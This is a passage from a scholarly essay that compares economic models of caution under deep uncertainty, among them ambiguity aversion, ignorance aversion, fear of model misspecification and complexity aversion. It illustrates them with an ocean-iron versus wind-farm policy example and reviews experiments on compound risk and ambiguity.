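Listing the states in more detail can change the choice. So far, the policy-maker has averaged the iron's results within each state. Suppose the policy-maker now lists the good and bad results separately, and gives each of the four new states a membership of 1 because all are fully possible.

| | s₁, iron works well | s₁, iron works badly | s₂, iron works well | s₂, iron works badly |
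|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind farm | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Ocean iron | 100 | 20 | 60 | −20 |
| Ocean scheme's lead | 60 | −20 | 40 | −40 |

The ocean scheme's total lead is now 40 instead of 20, more than the 36 that the wind farm could gain in the residual state. The weighted sum therefore favours the ocean scheme. So does minimax regret, because the largest regret is 60 for the wind farm and 40 for the ocean scheme. With limits of −10 and 120, the policy-maker has switched to the ocean scheme, although it has learned nothing new about the ocean.

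Halving the four memberships to 0.5 would restore the original choices. If the policy-maker used probabilities, it would have to make a similar adjustment, because the parts of a state must share its probability. Memberships don't have to add up to a fixed total, so the theory doesn't require this adjustment. Unless the policy-maker has some other way to keep the scale fixed, it can reduce the residual state's influence just by describing the familiar states in more detail.

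Dominitz and Manski accept that people may find it hard to assign a membership to a residual state, and plan to study whether decision-makers can do so in practice. The choice in the original example depends on this number, since with limits of −10 and 120, minimax regret favours the iron if the membership is below 1/6 and the wind farm if it is above.

### What could justify the limits?

Limits on an outcome nobody can describe may seem as hard to defend as a probability. Dominitz and Manski borrow the idea of setting limits from research on crime, where Manski and John Pepper had used it to study the effects of laws on capital punishment and carrying handguns. A researcher studying a new law might want to know what the local murder rate would have been without it. They could assume the rate would have stayed the same, or that it would have matched the rate in a similar place. These assumptions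 usually give different answers, and neither is likely to be exactly right.

Manski and Pepper assume instead that the rates differ by no more than some chosen amount. Suppose the murder rate was 8 before the law and is 6 in the similar place. If the missing rate is within 2 of 8 and within 1 of 6, it must be between 6 and 7. If the researcher assumes it is within 0.5 of both, no rate fits, so the data show that at least one of the limits is too narrow.

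The policy-maker has no such check on the residual state. It could take the worst surprise from earlier ocean interventions and add a margin, but it would again have to decide which interventions are comparable, and the records of their effects may be poor.

An agent can limit possible losses most reliably by restricting what she has at stake. Walker and Dietz's trader can't lose more than $100 on a $100 bet, whatever happens to the price of oil, so she needs no theory of oil prices to set a limit. A policy-maker could try to limit the harm from iron in the same way, by treating only a small area of ocean. But this works only if the effects stay inside that area, so the policy-maker still has to assume something about what the iron does.

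A high lower limit is especially hard to defend. To claim that the wind farm is better by at least 80, the policy-maker must be sure that no unlisted benefit of the iron would bring the difference below 80. The limit could be wrong if, for example, the blooms support a valuable fishery. Ruling out every such surprise would require knowing a lot about the residual state. An upper limit of 120 is also a strong claim, because it requires ruling out any unlisted harm from the iron that would push the difference above 120.

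In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) explains that weak assumptions can win wide agreement but give wide ranges, while strong assumptions give sharp answers that others may reject. He lists choosing assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion as a bad habit. Someone who already opposed the iron could set the lower limit at 80, and a supporter could set the upper limit at 60. The policy-maker can make such choices harder to get away with by publishing the point at which its decision changes. With two listed states, memberships of 1, 1 and 0.3, and a lower limit of −10, minimax regret leads it to choose the iron if the upper limit is below about 67 and the wind farm if it is above. People who disagree about the iron can then debate whether an unlisted harm of that size is credible.

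## How does this caution differ from ambiguity aversion?

The policy-maker has turned down the ocean scheme under several rules, most of which resemble the maxmin rule for Ellsberg's urn. Perhaps an agent that avoids the iron is simply averse to ambiguity and lacks a probability that the iron will work. If so, economists don't need a separate theory of poorly understood acts.

### When the two lead to different choices

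Suppose the policy-maker thinks the probability of s₁, a sensitive climate, could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, and is willing to judge the ocean scheme by its average payoff in each state.

| | s₁ | s₂ | Expected payoff if s₁ has probability 0.2 | Expected payoff if s₁ has probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind farm | 40 | 20 | 24 | 36 |
| Ocean iron, average payoff | 60 | 20 | 28 | 52 |

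Under the maxmin rule, the ocean scheme is worth 28 and the wind farm 24, so this ambiguity-averse agent chooses the ocean scheme. A wider range of probabilities could at most make the two options tie, because the scheme's average payoff is at least as high as the wind farm's in both states.

Suppose instead scientists establish that s₁ has probability exactly ½. The climate is no longer ambiguous, but an ignorance-averse policy-maker with 50 in φ still values the iron at 25.5 and the wind farm at 30.

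Ambiguity aversion and this caution can also lead the oil trader to opposite choices. Suppose she has no idea what moves the price of oil, but she knows from long records that the chance of a price above $110 is between 45 and 55 per cent. She knows exactly what would make Mighty Monty win, but thinks the chance that he has recovered could be anything from 40 to 60 per cent. Under the maxmin rule, each oil bet is worth $45 to her and each horse bet $40, so she prefers oil both times. Walker and Dietz's trader prefers the horse both times.

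### Adding the unknown factor to the table

These examples assume that the policy-maker can doubt the probabilities of the states while accepting even odds within each state. Someone who sees all this caution as ambiguity aversion can reject that assumption, because the policy-maker has no record of the iron to support even odds. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, recounts a general version of this point by Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler. If an agent has neither frequency data nor any symmetry in the problem to rely on, any single prior it adopts is somewhat arbitrary. Treating the possibilities as equally likely mistakes a symmetry that comes from ignorance for one that the evidence supports.

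The policy-maker could therefore split each state into "the iron works well" and "the iron works badly", and allow any probability of success from 0 to 1 within each original state. If s₁ still has a probability of ½, the lowest expected payoff is ½ × 20 + ½ × (−20) = 0. The wind farm is worth 30, so the maxmin rule now favours it. The worst-case rule gave the same values when the policy-maker applied it to the two coarse states.

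The results match because the maxmin rule, when it allows every probability inside a state, puts all the weight on the worst outcome there, just as Ghirardato's formula does when a = 1. For the ocean scheme, using a smaller a in Ghirardato's formula gives the same result as averaging the lowest and highest expected utilities with weights a and 1 − a. Ghirardato's non-additive beliefs also lead to Choquet expected utility, which Machina and Siniscalchi list among the main models of ambiguity aversion.

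The same method can produce less extreme caution. If the policy-maker is sure that the iron works with probability at least r in each state, the scheme's value under the maxmin rule is 80r. When r is just under 0.32, that value is 25.5, the same as for the ignorance-averse policy-maker.

The trader's choices fit this interpretation too. In another of Ellsberg's examples, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the urn with known proportions. Similarly, the trader prefers the horse whether the bets are on the original results or on their opposites. Ellsberg's informal account of ambiguity, quoted by Machina and Siniscalchi, refers to the amount, type, reliability and unanimity of someone's information about likelihoods. This account is broad enough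 to include knowing very little about what makes the iron work.

The economists Ortoleva and Rozen suggest, in slides from 2026, that a complex option can create "internal ambiguity" even when no probabilities are hidden. A person who can't work out what an option is worth may then be as cautious as if they were betting on Ellsberg's urn.

### The smooth ambiguity model

Walker and Dietz's agent assigns a single probability to each result, so a better comparison is with a theory of ambiguity that also uses probabilities throughout. In the smooth ambiguity model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, the agent considers several priors and gives each a probability μ(P) of being the right one. It values an act f in three steps:

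1. Calculate the expected utility of f under each prior.
2. Apply a function φ to each of these expected utilities.
3. Average the results, weighted by μ.

V(f) = Σ μ(P) × φ(expected utility of f under P), summed over the priors P

If φ is a straight line, this agent maximises ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, the agent dislikes acts whose expected utility depends a lot on which prior is right. Klibanoff and his co-authors describe the maxmin rule as the extreme case of their model, in which ambiguity aversion is infinite.

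Suppose the policy-maker thinks the probability of s₁ is either 0.2 or 0.8, with even odds. Let utility be linear and φ(x) = −exp(−x/50), the same function we used for the ignorance-averse policy-maker, who chose the wind farm. The expected payoff of the ocean scheme is 28 under one prior and 52 under the other. The average of φ(28) and φ(52) equals φ(38.6), so the scheme is as good as a sure 38.6. The same calculation gives 29.6 for the wind farm, so the policy-maker chooses the ocean scheme.

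Walker and Dietz use very similar mathematics but apply φ to something different. In the smooth model, the agent averages over the states and then applies φ to the expected utility of the whole act. In Walker and Dietz's model, the agent first applies φ to the separate payoffs an act might have within one state, then averages over the states.

Adding columns to the decision table can sometimes turn one calculation into the other. Suppose s₁ has a known probability of ½, and the policy-maker is uncertain whether the iron works in each climate.

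| The iron works well in | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Both climates | 80 |
| s₁ only | 40 |
| s₂ only | 40 |
| Neither climate | 0 |

If the policy-maker is sure that the iron works either in both climates or in neither, with even odds, the smooth model values it at 25.5. Walker and Dietz's formula gives the same figure. (The match is exact because φ is exponential, utility is linear, and the iron's good and bad payoffs are 80 apart in both states.)

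If all four cases are equally likely, however, the smooth model gives 32.2, and the policy-maker chooses the iron over the wind farm. The scheme is then less ambiguous because there is a ½ probability that it would succeed in one climate and fail in the other. Walker and Dietz's formula still gives 25.5 because it depends only on the probability of success within each state, which is ½ either way. An observer who knew the policy-maker's beliefs could therefore distinguish the two models by checking whether the policy-maker's choices depend on how success in one climate is correlated with success in the other.

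### Can the agent use the extra columns?

An observer can add a column such as "the iron works well" even if it only restates the result, as Walker and Dietz could object here and did object about the oil price. Their own theory already combines each state with every possible list of payoffs.

So both sides can use the detailed table, but they disagree about whether an agent should have the same attitude to all of its columns. A policy-maker might accept a gamble on the climate but refuse an equally likely gamble on the unexplained effects of the iron. Ambiguity aversion alone doesn't explain this difference if the policy-maker assigns a single probability to winning each gamble.

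The lack of a description also affects what the agent can investigate. A policy-maker that knows the iron works only when ocean currents keep it near the surface can send a ship to measure the currents. One whose column is labelled only "the iron works well" may have to pour in some iron to find out which column it is in. The two policy-makers could have the same payoffs and the same set of probabilities, and so make the same choice today, even though only the first knows what to measure.

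### Cautious agents that dislike hedging

Caution about complex acts is harder to reduce to ambiguity aversion. Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin agent satisfies Uncertainty Aversion, an axiom that requires an agent who is indifferent between two acts to like an equal mixture of them at least as much as either one. Valenzuela-Stookey's cautious agent violates this axiom, because a mixture of two simple bets can have too many payoffs for the agent to evaluate fully.

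The agent can dislike a mixture even when the two acts offer no opportunity to hedge. Suppose N is 2 and there are four equally likely events.

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Event 4 | Cautious value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act f | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 45 |
| Act g | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Half of each | 0 | 30 | 75 | 75 | 37.5 |

These acts are comonotonic, meaning that no two events have opposite rankings under f and g. A good result from one therefore never makes up for a bad result from the other. In Schmeidler's Choquet model, an agent that is indifferent between two comonotonic acts is also indifferent between either one and their mixture. Valenzuela-Stookey shows that a cautious agent never prefers such a mixture and often strictly dislikes it.

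The cautious agent does meet a weaker condition, which Hartmann and Kauffeldt proposed in a 2019 working paper, *A hierarchy of ambiguity aversion*. If a mixture of equally good acts has at most N payoffs, the agent must like it at least as much as each of them. A split between the iron and the opposite ocean scheme has two payoffs, 60 in s₁ and 20 in s₂, so the condition covers it when N = 2. A larger N is more demanding because the condition then covers more mixtures.

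Whether the cautious agent counts as ambiguity-averse depends on the definition. Formenti describes a broader one by Ghirardato and Marinacci, in which one agent is more averse to uncertainty than another if, whenever the first accepts an uncertain act instead of a sure payoff, the second does too. An agent is ambiguity-averse if it is more averse in this sense than some expected-utility maximiser. Valenzuela-Stookey's cautious agent and the ignorance-averse policy-maker both meet this definition, since each values every act at or below its expected utility. The definition is useful for identifying caution, but not its cause.

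Insurance choices can help to separate the causes. In the earlier example with four equally likely losses, a cautious buyer with N = 2 would pay up to $75 to lower a deductible from $500 to $400. A maxmin buyer would pay the same if, in the least favourable prior, the two largest losses had a combined probability of 0.75. Valenzuela-Stookey points out that if one prior makes large losses most likely overall, a maxmin buyer uses it to judge every ordinary insurance policy, and so behaves like someone who believes it. If both buyers are also offered a separate bet that pays $100 when the loss is $0 or $300, the maxmin buyer values it at $25. The cautious buyer, who has no difficulty with two payoffs, values it at $50.

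### When every model may be wrong

A maxmin agent assumes that one of the sets of probabilities it considers is right. But a policy-maker who has listed several models of the ocean may suspect that all of them are wrong. Formenti follows Hansen and Marinacci in distinguishing this concern, called model misspecification, from risk and ambiguity. An agent faces risk when it has one set of probabilities and doesn't know which outcome will occur, ambiguity when it doesn't know which of several sets of probabilities is right, and model misspecification when all of them may be wrong.

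The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a rule for an agent that has one reference model, q, but doesn't fully trust it. The agent considers every other set of probabilities p, and adds a penalty that grows with the distance between p and q:

V(f) = the minimum, over all p, of [expected utility of f under p + θ × R(p, q)]

R is relative entropy, the sum of p(s) × ln(p(s)/q(s)) over all states. It is zero when p and q are the same. The penalty parameter θ measures the agent's trust in its model. With a very large θ the agent maximises expected utility under q, and with a very small θ it considers little except the worst case.

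Suppose the policy-maker has linear utility, gives each of the four detailed states a probability of ¼, and sets θ to 50. The ocean scheme's total is lowest under a model in which "s₂, and the iron works badly" has a probability of 0.57. The scheme's expected payoff under that model is 5.8, and the penalty for the model's distance from q raises the total to 21.6. The wind farm's total is lowest, at 29.0, under a model in which the probability of s₂ rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

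The policy-maker chooses the wind farm, as it would if it were ignorance-averse. But an ignorance-averse policy-maker would value the wind farm at its full 30, because it understands what the wind farm will do in each state. The entropy rule reduces that value because the policy-maker also doubts the probabilities of the states themselves. The policy-maker that fears misspecification would therefore prefer a sure payoff of 29.5 to the wind farm, while the ignorance-averse one would still choose the wind farm.

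The two agree exactly if the policy-maker fully trusts the even odds for the climate and doubts only the odds that the iron will work. The penalty then applies separately within each state, so the iron is worth 45.5 in s₁, 5.5 in s₂ and 25.5 overall, while the wind farm is still worth 30. With linear utility and an exponential φ, ignorance aversion is therefore the same as a fear of misspecification limited to what the states leave unexplained.

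The ordinary risk-averse policy-maker from earlier also values the iron at 21.6 and the wind farm at 29.0. To tell the two policy-makers apart, an observer could offer each a fair coin toss for 100 or 20. The risk-averse policy-maker values the toss at 45.5, while the one who fears misspecification values it at 60, having no reason to doubt the coin.

An agent can also have several reference models and doubt them all. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2026), whose theory Formenti builds on, describe an agent with a set of models that it can defend on substantive grounds. The agent makes an entropy-style calculation for each model and then combines the results. The last column of the next table shows what happens if the policy-maker takes the lowest result.

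| | One trusted model, s₁ has probability ½ | Maxmin, s₁ has probability 0.2 to 0.8 | Entropy rule around ½ | Lowest entropy-rule value for 0.2 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind farm | 30 | 24 | 29.0 | 23.4 |
| Ocean iron | 40 | 28 | 21.6 | 11.3 |

The iron is the better choice in the first two columns and the worse one in the others. In this example, doubts about the climate alone don't count against the iron. The policy-maker changes its choice when it also doubts the even odds of success.

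### Avoiding a costly mistake

Savochkin (2014), in *Mistake Aversion and a Theory of Robust Decision Making*, models an agent that mainly wants to avoid a serious loss from using the wrong probabilities. The agent has a safe default option, a leading prior that it uses to compare acts, and a set of alternative priors. It chooses in two stages:

1. For each alternative prior q, reject any act whose expected utility is less than a fraction k(q) of the default's.
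2. Choose the remaining act with the highest expected utility under the leading prior.

Suppose the wind farm is the default. Savochkin's theory requires utilities of at least zero, so let utility be the payoff plus 20. With even odds throughout, the iron has an expected utility of 60 and the wind farm 50. Under an alternative prior on which the iron always works badly, its expected utility is only 20, or 40 per cent of the wind farm's. The policy-maker rejects the iron if k is 0.5 for that prior, but chooses it if k is 0.3.

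Once an act has passed the first stage, its performance under the alternative priors no longer matters. A maxmin agent that considers the same pessimistic prior would choose the wind farm in both cases. In an application to asset prices, Savochkin finds that deciding in stages can make investors seem more cautious about assets of medium volatility, and less cautious about highly volatile ones, than their choices elsewhere would suggest. The maxmin model doesn't produce that pattern.

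Mistake aversion also differs from the regret that Dominitz and Manski use. Someone who minimises regret might regret not choosing the winning lottery numbers. Savochkin's agent does not mind failing to predict the draw, as long as it had the right probabilities when it chose.

The result can depend heavily on where the utility scale starts. If the policy-maker added 60 to each payoff instead of 20, the iron would have two-thirds of the wind farm's utility even when it always failed, so it would pass with k at 0.5. The rule also does not depend on whether the policy-maker understands an act, because the alternative priors could express doubts about the iron, the climate or both.

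### Four ways to tell the causes apart

A policy-maker who rejects the iron could be averse to ambiguity, averse to ignorance, afraid that their model is wrong, or unable to evaluate so many payoffs. Aydogan, Berger and Théroude (2023), in *More Ambiguous or More Complex?*, conclude from experimental data that ambiguity and complexity can both affect people's choices. An observer can try to separate these causes by changing one feature of the problem at a time.

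**Hedging.** The policy-maker splits its budget equally between the iron and the scheme that succeeds exactly when the iron fails. All four causes predict that it will prefer the split, but the agent that has trouble with complexity benefits because the split has only two payoffs. The earlier pair of simple bets is a better test because a mixture of half of each has three payoffs, and only the agent that has trouble with complexity values that mixture below either bet alone.

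**Learning frequencies.** The policy-maker learns from extensive trials that the iron works half the time in each climate, but not why. An ambiguity-averse agent can now use a single probability, and values the iron at 40. Under Walker and Dietz's formula the value stays at 25.5, unless the policy-maker starts to treat the iron as a lottery with known odds. Their theory doesn't specify how good a record must be for that. The entropy rule gives the same value as before if θ stays the same, although good data might reasonably increase the policy-maker's trust in its model.

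Data may also make a complex act easier to evaluate. In one version of Valenzuela-Stookey's learning model, the agent can evaluate an act only if sampling error lowers the average of φ by no more than some tolerance. For the act that pays 0, 40, 80 or 120, with φ(x) = −exp(−x/50) and roughly normal errors, the reduction is about 0.0061 after 20 observations and 0.0015 after 80. An agent with a tolerance of 0.003 could therefore evaluate the act after 80 observations but not after 20. If N is fixed, however, more data about the probabilities make no difference.

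**Learning the mechanism.** The policy-maker learns that the iron works when currents keep it near the surface, but not how often that happens. The ignorance-averse agent can now add the currents to its list of states. If it still gives success a probability of ½, its value for the iron rises to 40. An ambiguity-averse agent that treats every probability for the currents as possible still values the iron at 0. This test would be hard to separate from the previous one at sea, because trials that reveal how often the iron works may also reveal why.

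A partner offers to simplify the act by replacing the iron's four payoffs with two, 100 if it works well and −20 if it works badly, in either climate. The average is still 40, but the payoffs are more spread out. The offer appeals only to an agent that has difficulty with the number of payoffs.

The table shows the value of the iron to four policy-makers with linear utility. The first uses maxmin and allows every probability of success. The second and third have 50 in φ and θ respectively, and the fourth is Valenzuela-Stookey's cautious agent with N = 2. Before any change, all four prefer the wind farm, which is worth 29.0 to the third and 30 to the others.

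| | Ambiguity aversion | Ignorance aversion | Fear of misspecification | Caution about complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 0 | 25.5 | 21.6 | 20 |
| Split with the opposite scheme | 40 | 40 | 36.1 | 40 |
| Frequencies known, mechanism unknown | 40 | 25.5 | 21.6 | 20 |
| Mechanism known, frequencies unknown | 0 | 40 | 21.6 | 20 |
| Two payoffs instead of four | −20 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 40 |

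## Do people avoid acts they do not understand?

People who don't understand an act usually also lack probabilities for its results, so in everyday choices it is hard to tell which of the two makes them avoid it. Experimenters can separate the two by offering people bets with odds that can be calculated, but only with difficulty.

Experiments on this question usually use a compound risk, a bet in which one random draw sets the odds of a second. The experimenter states every probability, but people have to calculate the overall chance of winning. Economists say that someone reduces a compound risk if they value it as much as a simple bet with the same overall chance. Someone who values the compound bet less than the simple one can't be reacting to unknown probabilities.

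### Four urns

In *Ellsberg Revisited*, Halevy (2007) offered 142 people at the University of British Columbia bets on four urns, each holding ten red or black balls. Each person chose a colour for each urn and named the lowest price at which they would sell the bet. A computer then generated a random offer and bought the bet if the offer was above that price. People had a reason to answer honestly, because too high a price could make them miss a good offer and too low a price could make them sell for too little. Each bet could win 2 Canadian dollars for 104 of the people and 20 for the other 38.

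| Urn | Contents | Average price, $2 prize | Average price, $20 prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 5 red and 5 black | $1.06 | $8.37 |
| Unknown | Any mixture of red and black | $0.88 | $6.66 |
| Eleven-ticket | A random ticket, numbered 0 to 10, sets the number of red balls | $0.93 | $7.25 |
| Two-ticket | A random ticket, numbered 0 or 10, sets the number of red balls | $0.95 | $7.74 |

The chance of winning is exactly ½ for every urn except the unknown one. Yet with $20 at stake, people asked $1.12 less for the eleven-ticket urn than for the even one. They asked $1.71 less for the unknown urn, so the reduction for the eleven-ticket urn was about two-thirds as large.

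People who applied one discount tended to apply the other. Only 23 people gave the same price for all three urns with known odds, and 22 of them gave that price for the unknown urn too. Halevy would have expected four or five to do so if the two attitudes were unrelated. Seventeen of the 22 priced every bet at exactly half the prize, so they may have calculated the expected value or picked a round number. The association is still significant without them.

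One explanation is that people think of the unknown urn as a compound risk and dislike it because they can't do the arithmetic, but many people's prices don't fit this. Among those who clearly priced the known urns differently, Halevy assigned 58 people to each of two groups. One group gave the two-ticket urn about the same price as the even urn, but priced the eleven-ticket urn differently. In the $2 round, this group's average prices were $1.11 for the even urn, $1.07 for the two-ticket urn and $0.85 for the eleven-ticket urn. We would expect this pattern if people had difficulty with the arithmetic, because two tickets are easier to deal with than eleven.

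The other group's average prices were $1.04 for the even urn, $0.96 for the eleven-ticket urn and $0.79 for the two-ticket urn. They discounted the easiest compound bet to calculate the most. Halevy and a colleague, Feltkamp, had suggested that people carry over a rule of thumb from repeated risks. Suppose someone wins $1 for each red ball in two draws from the same urn, with the first ball put back before the second draw. The even urn pays $2, $1 or nothing with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, while the two-ticket urn pays $2 or nothing with equal probability. The average payoff is the same, but the two-ticket urn is riskier. People who also avoid the two-ticket urn for a single draw, when both urns are equally risky, may be following this rule even though they understand the odds.

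### Students with and without mathematical training

In *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015) looked for the same association in students with different levels of mathematical training. They recruited 124 students from an elite French engineering school and 85 from other fields. In one of two experiments, 115 of the students valued bets similar to Halevy's, with a prize of €50.

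| | Halevy | Abdellaoui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | 142 | 115 |
| Valued all bets with known odds equally | 23 | 17 |
| Of these, valued the ambiguous bet differently | 1 | 4 |
| Valued the ambiguous bet the same as the simple one | 28 | 30 |
| Of these, valued some compound bets differently | 6 | 17 |

More than half of the students who didn't mind ambiguity still valued some compound bets differently from the simple one. Four other students valued every compound bet the same as the simple one but avoided the ambiguous bet. All four were engineers, so their caution probably didn't come from difficulty with probabilities, although four people are not much evidence.

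To pass the test for reducing compound risk, a student had to give the same value, to the nearest euro, to a simple bet and three compound ones. A student who understood the odds but answered €24 once and €25 the other times would have failed. This strictness may be why only about 15 per cent of the engineers passed, the same proportion as among the other students.

The average discounts are more informative in the other experiment, in which 94 students valued simple and compound bets with three different overall chances of winning €50.

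| Average discount for compound risk | Chance of 1/12 | Chance of 1/2 | Chance of 11/12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | €0.34 | €0.14 | €1.11 |
| Other students | €0.39 | €2.36 | €3.46 |

The engineers valued compound bets only slightly less than simple ones. The other students reduced their valuations more when they were likely to win, and hardly at all when the chance of winning was 1/12. Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest that people respond less to changes in probability when a risk is compound. Some earlier experiments found that people valued compound bets with a low chance of winning above the equivalent simple bets. If people treat other poorly understood acts the same way, they will undervalue a project that will probably succeed, but may be quite willing to try one with little chance of success.

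The order of the questions also affected the discount, which grew significantly with the chance of winning only among students who saw the compound bets before the simple ones. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) reports an experiment in which most of the participating students and policy-makers reduced compound risks with stated probabilities to equivalent simple ones, as long as the calculation was simple enough.

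### A lesson in probability

If people discount compound bets because they can't calculate the odds, teaching them how should remove the discount. Wu, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *On the Psychological Foundations of Ambiguity and Compound Risk Aversion*, tested this with 130 students in Hamburg who were not taking a mathematical subject. Half learned how to turn a compound risk into a single probability, while the other half learned three rules of Dutch grammar.

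The students then compared various bets with simple lotteries for the same prize. For each bet, Wu and colleagues estimated the chance of winning at which a student would be equally happy with the lottery or the bet. They did the same for the bet's reverse, which wins exactly when the original loses. The two chances should add up to 100 per cent, and any shortfall measures aversion. For example, if a student values each bet the same as a 40 per cent chance of the prize, the shortfall is 20 percentage points. As with the oil trader's two choices, pessimism about one side of a bet can't explain a shortfall.

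| Average shortfall, in percentage points | After the Dutch lesson | After the probability lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Compound risk, all mixtures equally likely | 14.4 | 2.3 |
| Compound risk, some mixtures more likely | 13.9 | 4.3 |
| Envelope with an unknown mixture of colours | 22.2 | 17.8 |
| Share price in Hong Kong | 26.2 | 21.4 |

The lesson almost eliminated aversion to compound risk. On the harder of two test questions, 74 per cent of those who took it could calculate the overall probability, compared with 28 per cent of the others. Both groups faced the same bets, so this is strong evidence that people avoid some bets because they can't work out what they are worth. Those who took the lesson may also have guessed from it how the experimenters thought a sensible person would choose, although it covered only the calculation.

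Ambiguity aversion was still substantial after the lesson. Those who took the lesson were more averse to the envelope than the Dutch group was to compound risk. Their average shortfall for the envelope was 4.4 points smaller than the Dutch group's, which is not a statistically significant difference. But the lesson may have had some effect on ambiguity aversion too, because the reported standard errors are compatible with anything from a decrease of about 12 points to an increase of about 4.

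The probability lesson also removed the correlation between aversion to the envelope and aversion to the simpler compound risk. The correlation was 0.64 after the Dutch lesson and −0.01 after the probability lesson. Some of this drop was to be expected, because almost nobody disliked compound risk after the probability lesson, which left little variation to correlate with anything. Other researchers had found a correlation as high as 0.86 after correcting for measurement error.

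Wu and colleagues conclude that people who can't calculate the odds of a compound bet have only a vague idea of them, and so treat the bet as ambiguous. This is close to the "internal ambiguity" that Ortoleva and Rozen describe. On this view, poor understanding is a separate cause of caution, but it works through the same dislike of uncertain probabilities that people show when betting on Ellsberg's urn.

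Wu and colleagues also suggest that ambiguity aversion may be a genuine preference, since it persists when people understand probability better. That doesn't show it is rational, because the students were taught how to combine probabilities but weren't given arguments for or against preferring known ones. The effect of the lesson also doesn't show that the untaught students were irrational to be cautious. They were wrong about the bet, but it may have been reasonable to discount a bet they couldn't evaluate.

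### Betting on an unfamiliar subject

When betting on share prices, the Hamburg students were in much the same position as the oil trader. They had to bet on whether a company's shares in Hong Kong were above or below 150 Hong Kong dollars on a particular day, with only a brief information sheet about the company. Like the trader, they tended to dislike both sides of the bet.

This fits Walker and Dietz's theory, but it also fits ordinary ambiguity aversion, because the students knew neither what moved the share price nor how often it was above 150. They didn't know the mixture of colours in the envelope either, but they understood exactly how the draw would settle the bet. If people had a strong additional dislike of things they can't explain, the students should have disliked the share bets much more than bets on the envelope. The difference was only about 4 points, and Wu and colleagues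 could not distinguish it from chance. But the students may have found the odds of the share bets less uncertain than those of the envelope, which could have hidden an additional dislike.

How well people think they understand a bet may also depend on what they compare it with. As Halevy reports, Fox and Tversky found in 1995 that people valued bets with known and unknown odds about equally when they weren't comparing the two. Fox and Tversky argued that a bet becomes less attractive when people are reminded that someone else knows more about it. Chow and Sarin later found that people preferred bets with known odds to bets whose odds nobody could know, and preferred both to bets whose odds were unknown only to them.

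If this applies to larger decisions, a policy-maker might approve the ocean scheme when it is the only proposal, but reject it when comparing it with a wind farm. Halevy is less sure that people really have no preference when they see only one bet. They may find a single bet hard to price and so give a fairly arbitrary answer, which would make a real difference harder to detect.

In some experiments, people show little ambiguity aversion even when they can compare the bets. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve replaced Ellsberg's urn with a deck of red, black and white cards and varied the proportion of red. They looked for the proportion at which each person was indifferent between betting on red and betting on black, then did the same for a choice between "black or white" and "red or white".

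Someone who treats black and white as equally likely will be indifferent in both choices when a third of the cards are red. An ambiguity-averse person will accept red in the first choice when fewer than a third of the cards are red, and will give up "black or white" in the second only when more than a third are. Binmore and colleagues expected to find ambiguity aversion, but assuming that black and white are equally likely predicted people's choices substantially better than the rival theories.

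Many people may therefore treat unexplained possibilities as equally likely, as the policy-maker did when it valued the ocean scheme at 40. Binmore and colleagues also note that most people avoid ambiguity when they stand to gain, but some studies find that they seek it when they stand to lose. The ocean scheme could bring gains or losses, so experiments that only offer prizes may not show how people would decide about it.

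### Too many payoffs

Other experiments make a bet harder to evaluate by adding payoffs instead of a second draw. Gu and Chan cite early studies in which expected utility predicted choices well when lotteries had the same number of outcomes, but most choices violated it when the numbers differed. Moffatt and colleagues found in 2015 that people avoided lotteries with more distinct outcomes. Ambiguity can't explain this, because the odds were known. Valenzuela-Stookey models this kind of difficulty by counting payoffs. The aversion weakened as the experiment went on, perhaps because practice made complex lotteries easier to evaluate.

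Outside the laboratory, people who struggle with complicated options don't always avoid them. Gu and Chan cite a 2017 study by Anagol and colleagues, in which life insurance agents tended to recommend whole life insurance, although customers could have done better with a combination of other investments. Egan similarly found in 2019 that brokers recommended dominated bonds. Unknown probabilities don't explain why a customer would buy a dominated product, because it is worse than an alternative in every state, and so worse whatever probabilities the customer assigns.

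Gu and Chan treat these cases as evidence of complexity aversion, since taking the recommended product saves the customer from comparing alternatives. But the customer may then own a product they understand poorly. Avoiding complicated comparisons is therefore different from avoiding poorly understood acts, and can lead people to choose them. These cases also depend on the advisers, who may have had their own reasons for recommending a bad product.

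### Prizes nobody has disclosed

In most of these experiments, people know what they will win once they know the colour of the ball or the price of the share. The policy-maker lacks exactly that knowledge about the iron. Albarrán, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *An experiment on outcome uncertainty*, came closer to its problem by withholding the prizes. They gave 279 students in Alicante lotteries with up to three of four possible prizes: €0, Y, X and €15. The students knew the probability of each prize, and that Y was smaller than X. What else they knew depended on their group:

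- One group knew the exact values of Y and X.
- Another knew only that a random draw had picked them from the whole numbers between 1 and 14, all equally likely.
- The last group knew only that they were whole numbers between 1 and 14.

A student in the last group might know that she had a ½ probability of winning Y without knowing what Y was. This is like a decision table with a set of outcomes in one cell. A student who applied the worst-case rule would count on €1 for Y and €2 for X. With a random draw, the averages would be €5 for Y and €10 for X.

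The students were less cautious when they knew less. Albarrán and colleagues estimate that the last group was more optimistic about Y and X than the group that knew about the random draw. This may be because they thought the experimenters had chosen generous prizes, not because they liked the uncertainty. Each student was in only one group, so none of them could compare a lottery with vague prizes to one with known prizes.

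Many students also seem to have simplified the problem. Albarrán and colleagues attribute 40 to 50 per cent of choices to a rule by which people first make a single estimate of each unknown prize, then value the lottery as if that estimate were correct. A policy-maker who did this would write 60 instead of {100, 20} for the iron in s₁, and 20 instead of {60, −20} in s₂. Even an ignorance-averse policy-maker would then choose the iron, because no unexplained variation would remain.

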